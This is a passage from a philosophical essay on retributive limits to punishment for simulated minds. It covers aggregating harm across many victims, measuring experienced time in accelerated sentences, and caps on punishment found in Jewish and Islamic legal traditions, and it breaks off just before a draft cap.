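For simulated minds, the number of victims may itself be uncertain. If all the minds were identical and had identical experiences, some philosophers would say that there were a million victims, and others that there was one victim whose experience ran on a million machines, so the deserved sentence could be a million years or one year. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that identical minds count as one. Each year after the first is then 90 per cent likely to be deserved. If the judge considers an undeserved year nineteen times as bad as failing to impose a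 deserved one, each year must be at least 95 per cent likely to be deserved, and the judge should stop after the first. If the judge considers it only four times as bad, the threshold falls to 80 per cent, and the judge should impose the full million years.

If the minds were all different, there were clearly a million victims, but a retributivist can still question whether their suffering can be added up. In *The Problem of Pain* (1940), the Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued that there is no such thing as a sum of suffering, because nobody suffers it. Each of the million minds suffered for a year. An offender who suffers for a million years will go through something that none of them did, and it may be far worse than a million separate years. Someone who keeps a hundred neighbours awake for one night each has deprived them of a hundred nights of sleep in total, but keeping that person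 awake for a hundred nights in a row would probably be fatal. According to Analytic Scholasticism, Adams also denied that harms simply add up.

One alternative is to compare the offender with each victim separately. After one year of torment, the offender has suffered as much as each victim did. The punishment might then be complete if its purpose is to restore equality between offender and victim, as in Reiman's first argument. But an offender who had tormented one mind could then torment 999,999 more without deserving another day of punishment, and Hampton could fairly say that such a sentence treats the additional victims as worthless. Reiman himself seems to add up the harms to different victims, since under the strict rule in his example, executioners would nearly kill a murderer once for every victim but the last.

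Most retributivists will want an answer between these, on which a crime with a million victims is much worse than a crime with one victim, but not a million times worse.

### Sentencing for many crimes at once

Judges face a small version of this problem when they sentence someone for several crimes. In many legal systems they must follow the totality principle, which requires the combined sentence to be proportionate to the offending as a whole. According to the official guideline in England and Wales, adding up the sentences for each offence usually doesn't produce a just total. Judges can shorten the individual terms or let the offender serve them at the same time. Someone who admits forty burglaries, each of which would alone receive a year, might serve six years rather than forty.

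When a judge sentences someone for many crimes to less than the sum of the sentences each crime would receive alone, lawyers sometimes call the reduction a bulk discount. This is awkward for retributivists. If each of forty burglaries deserves a year in prison, a burglar sentenced to six years seems to have received thirty-four years less than he deserves.

The best retributive defence of a limit on total punishment relies on the ranking of crimes. If murder carries forty years and sentences are simply added up, a burglar with enough convictions would be punished as severely as a murderer. Many people think that no number of burglaries is as bad as a murder, and keeping the burglar's total well below forty years respects that judgment. This argument works for minor crimes, but it can't limit the sentence for tormenting a million minds, because there is no worse kind of crime whose penalty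 that sentence must stay below.

A different defence is that later years in prison are harder than earlier ones, because friends drift away and normal life becomes harder to resume. Forty consecutive years would then hurt more than forty separate one-year terms, so a shorter term could match the total harm. But prisoners may also get used to prison, which would favour longer sentences. A community that runs minds on computers could also keep every year equally bad.

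The Supreme Court of Canada relied on dignity instead. After a gunman killed six worshippers at a mosque in Quebec City in 2017, prosecutors wanted him to serve 150 years before he could apply for parole, 25 for each murder. In 2022 the court struck down the law that allowed judges to add these periods together. It held that a sentence with no realistic chance of release denies that an offender could ever return to society. This reasoning depends on the human lifespan, because an uploaded prisoner could serve all 150 years, apply for parole and still have centuries to live.

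Retributivists who accept a discount must still decide how fast it should grow. The table shows the total sentence under three rules, assuming that tormenting one victim for a year deserves a one-year sentence.

| Victims | Simple addition | Square root of the number of victims | Each victim adds 10% less than the one before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 | 10 years | 3.2 years | 6.5 years |
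| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 32 years | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 years | 1,000 years | 10 years |

All three rules give more punishment for more victims, though in the last column the increase soon becomes too small to see. The totality principle doesn't determine which rule to use, because it only requires the judge to check that the total seems proportionate, and nobody has a sense of what is proportionate for a million victims.

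Only the last of the three rules sets a maximum. Under it, the two-hundredth victim adds about a fortieth of a second to the sentence. Any rule with a maximum, like Metz and Metz's asymptotic view, must eventually add almost nothing for each further victim. Someone who thinks that each victim has a claim to see the offender punished will find this very hard to accept.

For retributivists who value censure, a court can recognise every victim equally without imposing unlimited punishment. It can convict the offender a million times, naming each victim and condemning each wrong separately, while limiting the hard treatment that follows. Courts already do something similar when they record several convictions and have the sentences served concurrently. But this satisfies only people who think that blame can serve part of the purpose of punishment. A retributivist who believes that every victim's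 suffering must be matched by suffering will still object that the suffering of 999,999 victims remains unmatched.

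## A thousand-year simulated sentence measured against the limits

Setting punishments in years depends on a shared understanding of what a year of punishment is. The community in the running case plans to run the offender's mind for 8.8 hours, during which the offender will live through 1,000 years. The sentence is about as long as a night in a police cell by the clock, but the offender will experience it as longer than any punishment a human being has ever undergone. The community has to decide whether to count clock time or experienced time before it can compare the sentence with a limit.

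### Experience and shared interests

In *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, Kolber (2009) imagines two people, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and spend four years in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear, while Insensitive finds prison merely unpleasant. Kolber argues that their punishments are the same in name only, and that a retributivist who thinks both got what they deserved is measuring severity wrongly.

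Kolber's main reason for counting experience is that nobody may knowingly cause serious distress without a justification. Suppose a contaminant in a prison's water makes some prisoners far more anxious, and the warden could stop it by closing a valve. If experience did not count, nobody could object if he left the valve open. Kolber adds that retributivists already care about experience to some extent. If the state confines a man to his house for a week, and he happens to stay in and never finds out, few people would call that a punishment.

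A community that treats desert as an upper limit must keep Sensitive's suffering below that limit, though it does not have to make Sensitive and Insensitive suffer equally. It must therefore consider how the person serving the sentence will experience it, which for the offender in the running case will be like 1,000 years.

Andrew von Hirsch and Andrew Ashworth proposed a different measure in 2005, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with Kolber's. In their view, a punishment is severe to the extent that it interferes with interests people generally share, such as freedom of movement, privacy, and the choice of activities and companions. People want to choose their activities because they have to live through them, so the interference should be measured by the ten centuries the offender will live through without that choice, even though the offender is away for less than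 nine hours.

A few of the offender's interests depend on how much calendar time passes. An ordinary life prisoner would miss a child's wedding or a parent's last years, but this offender will not. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak suspects that severity may have no single measure, so that one punishment can be harsher than another in some respects and milder in others. That seems true of this sentence, which takes away the offender's choices for an extremely long time but separates him from his family only briefly.

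Several writers rejected Kolber's view. Simons (2009) states his conclusion in his title, *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*. In *Bentham on Stilts*, Markel and Flanders (2010) accept that prisoners experience punishment differently but deny that this matters much to how a liberal democracy should punish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that officials can intend a standard penalty while merely foreseeing that some prisoners will suffer more from it. Tailoring sentences to individuals would also encourage prisoners to exaggerate their sensitivity.

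These are reasonable replies about Sensitive and Insensitive, but they concern differences between people who receive the same penalty. In the simulation, officials choose the speed so that the offender will live through 1,000 years. So someone who thinks Kolber is wrong about ordinary prisons can still measure this sentence by the years the offender experiences.

### Credit for a night in custody

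Courts usually subtract the time a convicted person spent in custody before trial, a practice that also favours counting lived time. Kolber (2013) cites a case in *Against Proportional Punishment* in which the International Criminal Court sentenced a man to fourteen years minus the six he had spent in detention. Legally, though, detention before trial is not punishment, because the detainee is still presumed innocent. If only punishment counted towards what an offender deserves, the court would have punished this man six years too little.

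Hardly anyone believes that. Kolber thinks the best explanation is that people care about the total suffering and deprivation the state knowingly imposes, whatever it is officially called. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a difficult problem for retributivists. They could say courts give the credit out of mercy, but mercy is usually optional and this credit seems to be owed.

If the community also gives credit for time in custody, it cannot measure that time by the clock. Suppose it holds the offender for six months before trial at normal speed. By the clock, those six months would cover an 8.8-hour sentence 500 times over, and the offender would go free. Now suppose it holds the offender overnight at a million times normal speed, then imposes 1,000 years at normal speed. The offender would already have lived through 1,000 years in custody, but the court would deduct less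 than nine hours. Credit makes sense only if the community counts lived time, so it can't call the simulated sentence brief.

Kolber discusses a similar case of twins who deserve equal punishment. One serves his sentence on Earth and the other on a spaceship travelling near the speed of light, where a passenger might age four years while people on Earth age eight. Kolber thinks each twin's sentence should be measured roughly by his own clock. He sees no obvious moral reason to count the ticking of the twins' clocks but not "the ticking of their brains".

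It also makes no difference that neighbours may see the offender leave in the evening and return the next morning. Samoa skipped 30 December 2011 to match its trading partners' calendar. A prisoner held there from noon on the 29th to noon on the 31st served one day, even if everyone else thought it was two.

### A sentence that might be a gift

Kolber holds that harm is always a worsening from some baseline. In his example, a prisoner who has 10 units of quality of life a day but would have had 100 outside is harmed by 90 units a day. The baseline can be either the person's condition before the harm or the condition they would have had without it. The two are similar for most prisoners but very different for an accelerated mind.

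If the community compares the offender's life in prison with the life before it, the offender loses 90 units per lived day for 1,000 years. If it instead compares the sentence with what would have happened without it, the punishment leaves the offender far better off, because it replaces 8.8 hours of ordinary life, worth about 37 units, with 1,000 years at ten units a day, worth more than 3.6 million units.

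Few people would accept that conclusion about a prison, but the community cannot easily dismiss it. Owen Schaefer raised the difficulty in a comment on Roache's original post. Most prisoners prefer life in prison to death, so a court that extends their lives may benefit the people it means to punish. To be sure of harming them, it would have to make the extra years too unpleasant to be worth living, which Schaefer thought would be psychological torture. A defender of the sentence could avoid this dilemma by measuring harm against the prisoner's earlier life, but would then have to count a loss for each of the 1,000 years.

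Those losses need not be equal. Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur (2010), in *Retribution and the Experience of Punishment*, argue that people adjust quickly to many bad events, so the worst of prison tends to come near the start. If each year in prison felt 5 per cent less bad than the year before, a term of 1,000 years would be only about 15 per cent worse than a term of forty. If the improvement stopped when a year felt only a fifth as bad as the first, the longer term would be about twelve times as bad. In both cases, the longer term is twenty-five times as long but much less than twenty-five times as bad.

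Measuring severity by experience can help the community as well as its critics, because an offender who adjusts to the punishment may suffer less in later years. But nobody knows how people would adjust over several centuries, and the community would lose this defence if it kept the offender's mind from adjusting so that the punishment stayed vivid. Someone who measures severity by shared interests would probably give the nine-hundredth year the same weight as the first, because the offender is equally unfree in both.

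### Old cruelties and new ones

Responding to Roache's post, David Wallace objected that nobody needs new technology to make punishment worse. Whips, racks and starvation diets are "well-developed and mature technologies". Britain doesn't use them because people there think the state must not inflict such suffering, even on someone who has inflicted it on others. In Wallace's view, they have therefore given up the idea that a punishment must match the worst crimes. That leaves them no reason to look for new methods, and anyone who still holds the idea can use the old ones.

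Roache replied that there may be a "humanity gap" between the most severe sentences now in use and inhumane treatment, and that technology might let courts use that gap. Wallace's argument is strong against people who want torturers to suffer as their victims did, but weaker against very long confinement, because no old method could keep a prisoner alive for 1,000 years, and people who reject the rack still accept prison. They would have to decide whether enough extra time can make an acceptable punishment cruel.

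In *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, Davies (2014) thinks thirty years in prison is already more severe than most people can imagine, and that a term of more than ten average lifetimes would be grossly inhumane. He also considers drugs that speed up a prisoner's thoughts. The outside world could not keep pace, so the prisoner would be left alone with those thoughts, which Davies regards as psychological torture. A simulated prison could avoid this problem by running as fast as its inmates think. But Davies believes that 1,000 years of simulated hard labour would still do severe psychological damage, even though it could not injure a body.

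Davies admitted he has no principle for distinguishing severe but fair punishment from torture. Anders Sandberg, who was writing a paper on the subject with Roache, asked in the comments where such a principle could come from. He suggested that calling something inhumane might only express the customs of the time. A right to bodily integrity would explain why courts may lock people up but not put implants in them. Yet removing a bullet under local anaesthetic to use as evidence seems harmless, while decades in prison can change a person's body and personality. Sandberg also doubted that very long sentences would make life not worth living, because people adapt and can find hope in small things. Davies said he would change his mind if the evidence went against him.

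In the interview *More cyborg justice*, Roache suspects that "humane" often just means "familiar". She finds it horrifying that courts can imprison very young people until they die, though most people are used to it. If she is right, a community that has imposed thousand-year sentences for generations may sincerely consider them humane. An outsider who called them inhumane would need a reason that did not depend on familiarity.

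### When lives are longer

Davies replied to Sandberg that a general principle against inhumane treatment can forbid different things in different societies. He thought it would be inhumane today to keep someone alive for many normal lifetimes just to imprison them, but that the same sentence could be permissible if people ordinarily lived that long. Sandberg agreed and compared it with banning a parolee from the internet, which was a small restriction in the 1980s but now cuts a person off from much of ordinary life.

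One way to apply this idea is to measure a sentence as a share of a normal life. Forty years is half of an eighty-year life. A thousand years is twelve and a half such lives, but only half of a 2,000-year life. This measure seems fair for confinement, because a decade in prison takes up a smaller share of a longer life. It does not seem fair for pain, because an hour of torture hurts as much whether the victim will live for eighty years or 2,000.

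Courts might also punish by withholding life extension. *Lifespan Enhancement and Punishment*, a post on the same Oxford blog, suggests that refusing it to a prisoner may harm them only if their life then falls well short of what is normal at the time. Offenders might also forfeit access to the technology. For an uploaded prisoner, though, withholding life extension could mean switching off a mind that would otherwise keep running, which looks more like execution than refusing treatment.

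Sandberg pointed out that life extension could also make prisoners serve existing sentences of several hundred years, which they now escape by dying. A strict retributivist might welcome this, arguing that a court that said 1,000 years meant 1,000 years. Sandberg replied that if a justice system can tolerate a prisoner escaping 970 years of a sentence, it should also be able to tolerate an equally large change in response to new circumstances.

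If the community's courts passed thousand-year sentences before anyone could serve them, members may have understood them to mean that a prisoner should never be released. They could sincerely have supported such sentences without deciding that anyone deserved to *live through* 1,000 years.

### Shorter and harsher

Tomlin treats the amount of a punishment as its severity multiplied by its duration. A ten-year ban from a bowling club might then equal a month in prison. Retributivists appear free to choose either, as long as the offender gets the deserved amount. Tomlin thinks they should prefer the prison term, because they think it is bad for deserved punishment to go undelivered.

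Tomlin examines several accounts of why it is bad for deserved punishment to go undelivered. The badness may grow for as long as the injustice lasts, or for as long as a guilty person is alive and still owes punishment. It may instead depend only on whether the person eventually gets the full punishment. All of these accounts favour finishing early. To show why a prompt start is not enough, Tomlin imagines a court that bans an offender from Birmingham, Alabama, for 1,000 years. Even if the whole ban were as severe as a year in prison, the offender would die with most of it unserved.

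There is only a weak argument that the community has a retributive reason to run its sentence in a day rather than over ten centuries. The argument assumes that injustice gets worse as time passes, but even Tomlin doubts that the passage of time matters in itself. He imagines that Sleeping Beauty commits a terrible crime, after which she and everyone else involved sleep for 100 years. It is hard to believe that the injustice grows while they sleep, and the same seems true while a mind is held in storage. Tomlin also assumes that everything else is equal, which is false if a wrongful conviction is much harder to correct at high speed.

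His argument more strongly supports shortening the sentence *as lived*. If the offender deserves 1,000 units of punishment, the community could deliver one unit a year for 1,000 years or forty units a year for twenty-five. Some have defended short, harsh punishment as kinder. In *Dan Markel's Quest for a Gentler, Richer Retributivism*, Logan (2026) recalls a 1980s graduate seminar with the criminologist Graeme Newman, who openly argued that electric shocks were more humane than prison. Roache imagines a drug that would make offenders feel intense empathy and remorse, and suggests that taking it might be more humane than spending decades in prison.

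Tomlin allows that respect for persons may forbid punishments above a certain severity. But if the deserved amount of suffering is fixed, a limit on severity makes the sentence longer. With a maximum of five units a year, an offender who deserved 1,000 units would need 200 years to undergo them. If the community became gentler and lowered the maximum to one unit a year, the sentence would grow to 1,000 years. A limit on severity therefore cannot keep sentences short unless the community also limits the total suffering.

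### The case under each limit

Suppose the community plans to confine the offender in conditions about as bad as a present-day prison's, and the murder took fifty years of life from the victim. The thousand-year sentence is then twenty times as long as the time the victim lost. The figures for doubt and lost understanding come from the invented probabilities used earlier.

| Limit | Verdict on 1,000 years | Reason | Weak point |
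| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal suffering | Forbids it | It is 20 times the victim's lost years | Some people think no number of years equals a death |
| Similarity in kind | Permits it | Confinement can share a feature that made the crime wrong | It sets no length |
| Ranking of crimes | Permits it | Lesser crimes can still receive less | Every sentence can grow together |
| Forty-year anchor | Forbids it | It is 25 times the term for murder | The community can choose a higher anchor |
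| Desert as a ceiling | Permits it | Members believe the offender deserves 1,000 years | It supplies no figure of its own |
| Half to three-quarters of the deserved term | Reduces it to 500–750 years | The offender should get only part of the full penalty | A huge starting figure stays huge |
| Mercy and parsimony | Permit it | Mercy is optional, and members want the deserved suffering for its own sake | They bind only people who count the suffering as a cost |
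| Doubt about the amount | Reduces it to 400 or 40 years | Punishing too much is worse than punishing too little | It gives no reason for restraint to people who are certain |
| Doubt about guilt | Forbids running it in a day | An appeal would come too late | Running it slowly, with reviews, meets most of the objection |
| Understanding the blame | Ends it after about 223 years | The offender may no longer understand the charge | Officials could check, repair or restore the mind |
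| Return to normal relations | Counts against it | The offender would come back after ten centuries away | A deeply remorseful offender might accept the term |
| Dignity | Permits tolerable confinement | Length alone need not degrade anyone | The rule comes from outside the community's three principles |

Of the limits, only equal suffering and the anchor rule out the sentence because of its length, and both rest on comparing a death with years in prison. Someone who rejects that comparison can therefore reject both limits. The victim's six months of torment would make up the difference only if they were as bad as 950 years in prison.

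If the community planned 1,000 years of torment instead, the sentence would violate dignity from the first day. It would also be a clearer violation of equality, probably even for people who think no prison term equals a death. Centuries of torment would make a mental breakdown much more likely. The sentence would still be compatible with the ranking of crimes.

### Three changes to the case

Suppose first that people in this society normally live for 2,000 years and that the victim lost 1,250. A sentence of 1,000 years would be shorter than the life the offender took, so equality would permit it. The anchor would permit it too if the community kept the same ratio, because forty years is four-fifths of fifty and 1,000 is four-fifths of 1,250. The ban on torment would not change, but the limit based on understanding would probably weaken. Minds that usually stay lucid for 2,000 years might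 have only a one in 10,000 chance each year of losing the ability to understand their punishment. The chance of that loss over 1,000 years would be under 10 per cent, below the earlier stopping point of 20 per cent.

Suppose that lives are of ordinary length but the offender killed many people, each of whom lost fifty years. If the losses simply add up, equality permits a 1,000-year sentence for twenty victims, and the anchor permits it for twenty-five. If the total grows only with the square root of the number of victims, a 1,000-year sentence requires 400 victims under equality and 625 under the anchor. If each victim adds 10 per cent less than the one before, the total can never exceed ten times the figure for one victim. Equality would then allow at most 500 years and the anchor at most 400, even for the million victims of the earlier example. The number of victims is not evidence that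 the court has convicted the right person, or that the offender will still understand the charge after 800 years.

Finally, suppose that the offender killed one person, but members believe God has commanded them to impose 1,000 years. If they take the command to reveal what the offender deserves, it replaces the forty-year anchor, and they can reject any human comparison that gives a lower figure. They would no longer need to estimate the deserved amount, though they could still doubt whether the command was genuine or whether they had understood it. They would also still have to determine whether this defendant was the murderer and, if the command was to punish the murderer, whether the mind in the final century was the one God had condemned.

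Retributivists might instead believe that God commands them to impose 1,000 years, even if the offender deserves only 40. The command would then conflict with their principle that nobody may suffer more than they deserve. They would have to choose between the two, and if they obeyed the command, they could not call the extra 960 years retribution.

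## Defending a cap in the community's own terms

The community can keep all three of its retributive principles while rejecting both limits that rule out its sentence as too long. But its members presumably have other beliefs. They may follow a scripture, respect a line of earlier judges, or think that human courts make mistakes that God does not. An outsider who wants them to adopt a cap can look for premises among these beliefs, even ones the outsider thinks are false.

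### Arguing from someone else's premises

The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of argument reasoning from conjecture. In *Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he describes people who argue from what they believe are others' basic doctrines, religious or secular, and try to show that those doctrines leave room for a reasonable political conception of justice. Rawls insists that they be sincere, explain openly what they are trying to do, and admit that they do not hold the premises themselves.

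An outsider who thinks that nobody deserves to suffer would therefore have to begin by telling the community so. The outsider could then point out, for example, that the community's judges have always preferred to err towards leniency, which is hard to reconcile with a sentence of 1,000 years when members disagree about how much punishment is deserved. To be sincere, the outsider must also report conclusions they don't welcome. If the best reading of the community's beliefs supports a limit of 400 years, an outsider who tells members that it supports a limit of 40 is manipulating them.

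In 2012 the legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman defended reasoning from conjecture against the charges that it is insincere, that it amounts to cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret a doctrine they reject. According to Stevens and Clayton's *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, he replied to the charge about authority that outsiders can study a tradition for years and show their credentials. He added that if believers say nobody raised outside the faith could understand it, then the faith is a poor basis for exercising political power over others. This last reply seems especially strong in a criminal case, because a community that proposes to punish someone for 1,000 years should be able to explain its reasons to that person, who may not share its faith.

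The philosopher Baldwin Wong answers the charge of insincerity by requiring outsiders to disclose what they really believe and to be willing to change their minds. His example is a speech the American senator Bernie Sanders gave in 2015 at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders told the audience that he was a secular Jew and quoted the New Testament to argue that Christians should regard income inequality as a great moral issue. Stevens and Clayton accept Wong's conditions but think that a speaker can meet them and still *seem* insincere. Listeners may suspect that a stranger's political aims have biased the interpretation, or find it arrogant for a stranger to explain their own religion to them. Stevens and Clayton would rather leave the task to fellow believers.

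Badano and Nuti (2019), in *The limits of conjecture*, are more pessimistic. They consider efforts to dissuade Muslim citizens from rejecting liberal democracy, and argue that few people know enough to reason well from another person's doctrine. They also argue that such hostility has social, economic and political causes, so a better reading of scripture will not remove it. That is a serious objection to using conjecture to change minds, but a weaker one to using it to find out what a community's beliefs imply. The community might have good reasons of its own to accept a cap and still refuse.

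### An-Na'im on penalties that God has fixed

In a 1992 essay, Abdullahi Ahmed An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born legal scholar and a Muslim, asked how the international ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment could apply to a penalty such as amputation for theft, which the Qur'an prescribes. Such penalties are called *ḥudūd*, the plural of a word meaning "limit". Islamic Law Blog's *Can the severity of ḥudūd punishments be adjusted* (2025) quotes the jurist al-Mawardi (d. 1058), who explained that they have this name because God determines the levels of punishment.

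An-Na'im argued that outsiders who call amputation cruel will not persuade believers, because a believer cannot accept that God has commanded something cruel. Many believers also think that an offender punished in this life escapes a far worse punishment in the next, so the penalty may even be a kindness. He therefore thought that any limit would need a justification from within Islam. He doubted that reinterpretation would ever abolish amputation in Islamic law, but thought that Muslims could greatly restrict its use, for instance by insisting on strict proof and requiring the state to relieve poverty before it punishes theft.

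An-Na'im's later work applies the same approach to human rights in general. According to Baderin's *Engaging with Abdullahi An-Na'im's Philosophy on Islam and Human Rights* (2022), he holds that human rights can work only when they have "sufficient cultural and religious legitimacy". He wants members of each culture to debate its norms among themselves while talking with people from other cultures, and he expects all sides to accept that their formulations may change. Some critics worry that this gives repressive governments an excuse. An-Na'im replies that there are limits to what a culture may justify, and that liberals also argue from within a culture.

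This kind of work can be dangerous for insiders. An-Na'im took his method of interpretation from his teacher Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, whom the Sudanese government hanged for apostasy in 1985. An outsider who leaves the argument to believers, as Stevens and Clayton recommend, may also be leaving them to face the danger.

A penalty fixed by God helps an outsider who is arguing for a cap, because the community already has one for the crime it covers. If the Qur'an prescribes 100 lashes, a judge who orders 200 disobeys it as clearly as one who orders none. New technology does not raise that cap. The outsider's case is harder when members believe God has fixed an enormous penalty.

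### How the rabbis narrowed biblical penalties

Jewish law shows how far interpreters can narrow a punishment without rejecting the text that prescribes it. The Mishnah, compiled around 200 CE, requires a person who injures someone to pay for the damage, the pain, the medical treatment, the lost time and the humiliation. The Babylonian Talmud, a commentary on the Mishnah completed some centuries later, discusses why the offender does not lose an eye, given that Exodus prescribes "an eye for an eye" (Bava Kamma 83b–84a).

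The rabbis give several answers. The Book of Numbers bans payment for a murderer's life, which suggests that a court may take payment for a limb. One rabbi asks what the court should do if one man's eye is large and the other's is small, and another asks how it could punish a blind man who has blinded somebody. The school of Hezekiah gives the answer most useful to a defender of a cap. It argues that Scripture demands an eye for an eye, not an eye *and a life* for an eye, and that an offender might die of the wound if the court put out his eye.

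None of the rabbis calls the literal penalty barbaric. They argue from the wording of scripture and the need for equal treatment, and Hezekiah's school relies on the ban on excess that retributivists already accept. The twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides denied that there had been any reform. He wrote that Moses had received the rule of payment at Sinai and that every Israelite court since Joshua's had followed it. The historian Josephus gives reason to doubt this. Writing in the 90s CE, he described a law under which the offender lost the same body part unless the victim agreed to take money. The verse was already many centuries old, so the change was slow. The scholars who completed it were ones the community already trusted to interpret its law.

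Deuteronomy contains something closer to a cap. Under 25:2, a judge is to have an offender beaten with a number of strokes in proportion to the offence. The next verse sets a maximum of forty, so that "your brother" is not degraded in your sight. A worse offence therefore brings more strokes, but never more than forty, however grave it is.

The rabbis lowered the maximum to thirty-nine lashes. They had probably done so by the 50s CE, when the apostle Paul wrote that he had five times received forty lashes less one. Maimonides explained the lower limit as a safeguard, because an official who miscounted by one would still not exceed forty. The Mishnah also requires the court to estimate how many strokes the offender can bear and to order no more than that.

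A limit based on dignity comes from outside the theory of retribution, but it can still be part of a community's own beliefs. For people who accept Deuteronomy, the rule of proportion and the ban on degradation appear in neighbouring verses of the same law and have the same authority.

The history also shows how a cap can fail. Deuteronomy's maximum covers only beatings, and eight verses later the same chapter orders a court to cut off a woman's hand for seizing a man's genitals in a fight. The rabbis made executions very hard by requiring two eyewitnesses who had warned the offender beforehand. Yet the Mishnah says that a court should lock up a murderer whom it cannot convict for lack of proper witnesses, and feed him on meagre bread and water. Some of the mildest rabbinic statements were also easy to make, because they date from a time when Jewish courts had lost the power to execute. Rabbi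 Akiva and Rabbi Tarfon said that nobody would ever have been put to death if they had sat on the high court. Rabban Simeon ben Gamaliel answered that they would have increased the number of murderers in Israel.

### Doubt and excess harm in Islamic law

Muslim jurists narrowed the fixed penalties mainly through the maxim that judges should avert them in cases of doubt. A ninth-century collection by the scholar al-Tirmidhi includes a longer saying that it is better for a ruler to err in pardoning than in punishing. He thought the version that was not traced back to Muhammad was more reliable. A community that accepted this saying would already believe that excess is worse than leniency, the premise needed for the argument from doubt about the amount.

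The jurists counted as doubt both uncertainty about the facts and uncertainty about whether the law applied. A man who stole from the public treasury might escape amputation because, as a Muslim, he owned a share of it. In Oasis' *Why Stoning Sakineh Is a Mistake*, a speaker extends the idea to the entire system. The schools of law disagree so much about evidence that the same facts can lead to stoning in northern Nigeria and acquittal in Sudan. The speaker concludes that a truly pious person should admit there is too much disagreement and room for error to apply such penalties today.

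Other jurists limited the harm a penalty could do. Syed Atif Rizwan's *Mitigating Punishment's Overreach* (Contending Modernities) discusses the Qur'anic verse that prescribes 100 lashes for unlawful sex and tells believers not to let mercy stop them. Two early commentators, al-Dahhak (died 724) and Muqatil (died 767), took this to mean that nobody could suspend the penalty. But al-Shaybani (died 805) wanted a court to wait until a sick offender had recovered. Al-Shafi'i (died 820) held that the court must change the form and number of the lashes if a weak offender might die of them. He relied on a report about a frail man whom Muhammad had sentenced to 100 lashes. When people warned that the man would not survive, Muhammad ordered a single blow with a palm branch of 100 stalks.

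Al-Shafi'i's reasoning is close to that of Hezekiah's school. If the law prescribes lashes or the loss of an eye, a court that also causes death inflicts something the law did not prescribe. An outsider could put the same argument to the community in the running case. Its judges have prescribed confinement, but if ten centuries of it would also destroy the prisoner's mind or every tie the prisoner had, they would be imposing harms they did not prescribe. The community could add those harms to the sentence, but it would then have to defend them as deserved.

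Some of these changes happened much faster than the rabbinic ones. According to Muslim tradition, the caliph Umar suspended amputation for theft during a famine, within about a decade of Muhammad's death in 632. He could order this as caliph, whereas the jurists had to persuade one another, and the maxim about doubt took roughly two centuries to become settled law.

Here too, the restraint was partial, because when doubt ruled out a fixed penalty, a judge could often impose a discretionary one (*taʿzīr*) instead. The school of Abu Hanifa limited discretionary floggings to thirty-nine lashes, fewer than the smallest fixed penalty, while the school of Malik set no such limit. *A Decolonial Critique of the Maqāṣid-Based Approach to Sharīʿa* objects that modern calls to suspend the fixed penalties neglect the punishments that states impose at their own discretion. The article also argues that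 this focus on fixed penalties reflects a colonial way of thinking, which repeats the charge of cultural imperialism, but against reformers who argue from Islamic premises.

Restraint can also be lost. *Why Do Muslims Execute Innocent People*, published by the Middle East Forum, an advocacy organisation critical of Islamism, says that modern legal codes seemed likely to soften religious penalties in the early twentieth century, but that traditionalists revived those penalties in recent decades.

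### Whether retributive societies hold back

These traditions show that retributive communities can restrain themselves, but not that they usually do. The legal historian James Whitman, whose book *Harsh Justice* appeared in 2003, thinks that retributive philosophy has made punishment worse. It revived among American academics in the same decades that American punishment became exceptionally severe, and he does not believe this was a coincidence.

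The severity of American punishment is hard to dispute. *Retribution and Reform* (Flanders, 2010) cites Whitman's estimate that American convicts serve five to ten times as long as similar French ones. The United States had about 2.3 million people in prison or jail at the time. Its incarceration rate per person was eight times that of France and twelve times that of Japan.

The courts did little to stop this. As Alice Ristroph notes in *Proportionality as a Principle of Limited Government* (2005), the Supreme Court in 2003 upheld two consecutive terms of twenty-five years to life for a man who had stolen videotapes worth about $150. That same year it reversed a $145 million punitive damages award against an insurance company as disproportionate to the wrong. Ristroph thinks that tying proportionality to theories of why we punish, usually retributive ones, has weakened it. Judges then treat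 a claim that a sentence is excessive as a dispute between rival theories, and leave it to legislatures. She would treat proportionality as a limit on state power, like the limits on searches or taking property, that applies whatever the state's purpose in punishing.

Flanders defends retributivism but concedes a good deal to Whitman. He points out that Whitman never makes clear how philosophers' theories lengthened sentences, and that many retributivists could fairly deny responsibility. But he thinks it is easier to forget that punishment tends to become harsh when we believe that it achieves something good or honours a prisoner's right to be punished. He prefers an older kind of retributivism, which he finds in Augustine and Adam Smith, where punishment is necessary partly to restrain vengeful feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says there are empirical reasons for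 worry, but that the evidence may show correlation more than causation.

In *The Disutility of Injustice*, Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010) found that popular American crime-control laws impose much harsher punishments than ordinary people think the offenders deserve. They wrote scenarios around seven kinds of law, including "three strikes" rules for repeat offenders, heavy drug penalties, the trial of juveniles as adults, and felony murder, which can make someone guilty of murder for an unintended death during another crime. They used a separate set of "milestone" scenarios for comparison. The finding is evidence against the view that retributive beliefs produced these laws, since one would expect people who hold those beliefs to approve of them.

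Earlier experiments cited in the article support the same conclusion. When people assign punishments, they look mainly at how blameworthy the offender is, and much less at how dangerous the offender is or whether the sentence will deter others. So the harshest American laws seem to be based more on crime control than on desert. Robinson and colleagues explain that a democracy could still pass them because news reports leave out facts that people need to understand a sentence, voters assume the most shocking crimes are typical, and politicians fear losing the next election.

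This is good evidence against the view that retributive feeling alone drives severity, but it gives only limited support for a cap in the running case. The laws in the study are severe towards people who bear less blame than their sentences suggest, such as drug offenders or accomplices who never meant to kill. They do not cover deliberate torture and murder, where ordinary people may well be as harsh as the law or harsher. The participants also lived in a country where nobody could serve 1,000 years.

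The study suggests a test that an outsider could propose to the community. Each member would read a full account of the crime, including the offender's history and what every century of the sentence would be like, and then privately write down a term before hearing anyone else's. If most wrote 1,000 years, the outsider would learn that they really do believe the offender deserves that long. If most wrote 60, the community's official view of desert would be harsher than its members' own, and the outsider could defend a cap by reporting the result.

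### A draft of the cap

A cap that such a community could accept might read as follows.

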